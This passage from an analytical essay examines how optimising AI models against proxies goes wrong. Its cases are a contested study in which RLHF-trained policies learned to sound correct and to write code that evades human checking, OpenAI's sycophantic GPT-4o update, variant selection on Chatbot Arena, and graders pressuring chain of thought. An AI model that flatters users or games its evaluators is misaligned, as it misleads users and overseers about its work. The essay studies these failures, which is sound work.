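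Under those conditions, the policy had little chance of learning to be correct, and the approval model could not reward it for being correct, so it could only learn to sound correct. In the critics' reproduction, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then reran the setting with the general approval model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's had stayed near 50%.

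The critics conclude that the missing text accounts for all the reward hacking they had reproduced, but their follow-up test doesn't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. The new model or the reasoning step must therefore explain part of the difference. They also count only a rising score with falling accuracy as reward hacking, which excludes the rising approval with nearly flat accuracy that Wen and colleagues had found. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

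In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team says that many training frameworks shorten text, and that it deliberately withheld the passage from the judge to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This defence has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, and the raters had three minutes. But a developer who wants correct answers would not normally hide the source from both the policy and its judge.

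The programming result has held up better under criticism. The policy's input limit cut off about a third of the problems, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The study is reasonable evidence that a policy can learn to pass the checks people make when they can't examine everything, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the judge has the information it needs.

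Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They say that optimising for human feedback has already misled people in released products, where developers trained models on users' reactions rather than paid annotators' judgements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

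OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives a more complicated explanation.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also increased sycophancy.

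An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its user rating by 1.5 points. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.25 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 55%, flattery raises the total by 0.13 points. The primary signal still detects flattery as well as before, but the gain on the additional proxy now outweighs the penalty. A pass mark on the primary signal would have limited how far the policy could lower that score in exchange for higher user ratings.

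The table sets out the measures that OpenAI describes and whether each covered flattery.

| Measure | Use | Did it cover flattery? | Result before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward signal | Training | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not published |
| Thumbs ratings | Training, new in this update | It sometimes rewarded agreement | Not published |
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Review before release | No specific test | Generally good |
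| Safety tests | Review before release | Mostly covered misuse and high-stakes questions | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Review before release | No, it recorded what people liked | Good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Review before release | Not explicitly | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |

The user trial provided little independent evidence, although it resembles a held-out measure. OpenAI's trials record thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Fresh ratings from other users can show that a model has overfitted to the ratings in its training data, but not that people in general reward agreement. A short trial also provides little evidence of how people feel after months of flattery, and OpenAI says it did not fully account for how use changes over time.

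None of OpenAI's held-out measures tested specifically for flattery. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Among the held-out measures, expert testers' impressions came closest to detecting flattery. None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. Their concerns did point to the problem but could not block the release. OpenAI weighed them against good test results and a successful trial, and released the update.

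Most of OpenAI's fixes concern the release decision. It promised to treat faults such as deception or a poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that it planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy, and give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it kept the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, or with what weight.

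The cause remains uncertain. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison run without the thumbs signal. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no scores that outsiders could check. The episode is much better evidence that a whole set of measures can miss the same fault than that any one signal caused the fault. It became public because the flattery was obvious, and a milder version might have raised the same scores without drawing complaints.

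### Chatbot Arena and the choice of variants

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with a formula much like the one used to train approval models. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. People bring new prompts every day, so no developer can memorise the test.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million comparisons with their own observations of the site. They found that developers could privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google in the same period. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of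 the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

A developer who picks the model variant that scores best in the site's human votes is optimising against those votes without training on them. Choosing among training runs by score has the same effect on whatever the score measures. The dispute with the site's operators is largely about how much of the winning variant's lead is due to luck in the votes and how much to people preferring it.

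The part of a lead that is due to luck is easy to estimate for identical variants, because luck is the only thing that can separate them. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The published margins from an experiment that Singh and colleagues ran on the site imply a standard error of about 11 points.

| Identical variants tested | Expected lead of the best, 3,000 votes each | Expected lead of the best, margins as in the experiment |
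|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 points |

In that experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena's operators reply in *Our response* that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. They are right, since two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average at this precision. But if a developer publishes only the higher rating, the noise inflates the published score.

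The size of the effect in the paper's simulation is unclear. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another about 50 points from 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators object that an early version drew ratings from a bell curve, so the gain depended on the spread the researchers had chosen. The operators' own simulation, based on real votes, gives about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the table's figure. They add that this bias fades once the chosen model collects fresh votes.

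Fresh votes remove the part of a variant's lead that came from luck, but not the part that comes from people liking it better. The operators see no problem with the second part, because they consider helping developers find their best model to be one of the purposes of a benchmark. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, a somewhat bigger gap than luck would usually produce, and nine models ranked between them.

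Whether selecting for appeal is harmless depends on what makes a variant appealing. Suppose a developer has 27 variants whose lasting appeal has a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the variance comes from quality and half from tone and formatting, and both follow bell curves. The most appealing variant then has about 40 points more appeal than the average one, but only about 20 of those points reflect better answers. New votes would still show the full 40-point advantage because new voters share the old voters' tastes.

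Llama 4 suggests that the gap can be large. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that Meta had announced a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That rating put it second on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different version. In a statement that Willison quotes, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when they added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder's article also warns that differences in score between models are often marginal.

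The fall in rank shows that a developer can raise a model's rank in human voting a long way by tuning it for that purpose. It doesn't show how much selection contributed, because Meta had customised the experimental version as well as testing many variants, and nobody outside Meta has published the scores of the other 26. It also doesn't prove that the standard version is the better model.

Developers can also train on data from Chatbot Arena, and some get far more of it than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. In a controlled test, they fine-tuned a model on a mixture of examples. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed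 prompts and a language-model judge, so the test doesn't measure how human voters would judge the model. That is fair, but a large gain on one measure with small gains on others is what one would expect from training towards a particular proxy.

The operators promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release, which addresses luck. Singh and colleagues instead want the site to publish every variant's score and limit each developer to about three at a time. In the example above, choosing from three variants instead of 27 would cut the selected appeal from 40 points to 17, so a limit also reduces selection for taste. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. That is true only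 if those preferences are the goal and not a proxy for something else, such as accurate and useful answers.

### What developers disclose about graders and tests

To judge whether a developer has over-optimised a released system, outsiders would need to know which signals it trained on, how it weighted them, which tests it used to choose between versions and which tests it held out. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update partly describe the training signals but don't give their weights.

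OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers a request. OpenAI trains the router on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Flattery can't raise measured correctness, but the card doesn't specify how much weight that measure has.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance, which OpenAI had studied but did not test for when it released an update to GPT-4o. Language models grade the answers, so the results depend on how well those graders detect the problem. The 2026 system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes the training data in general terms, as public information, material from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Outsiders can't tell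 from this list which human judgements became rewards.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist interprets Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 to mean that the company runs the same tests on many snapshots of the model and uses the results to guide further training. nostalgebraist also infers an unstated rule that training continues until the model passes enough tests, which would mean the released model was bound to pass most of them.

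OpenAI has also disclosed that graders accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that monitoring still worked afterwards. In an outside review, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis.
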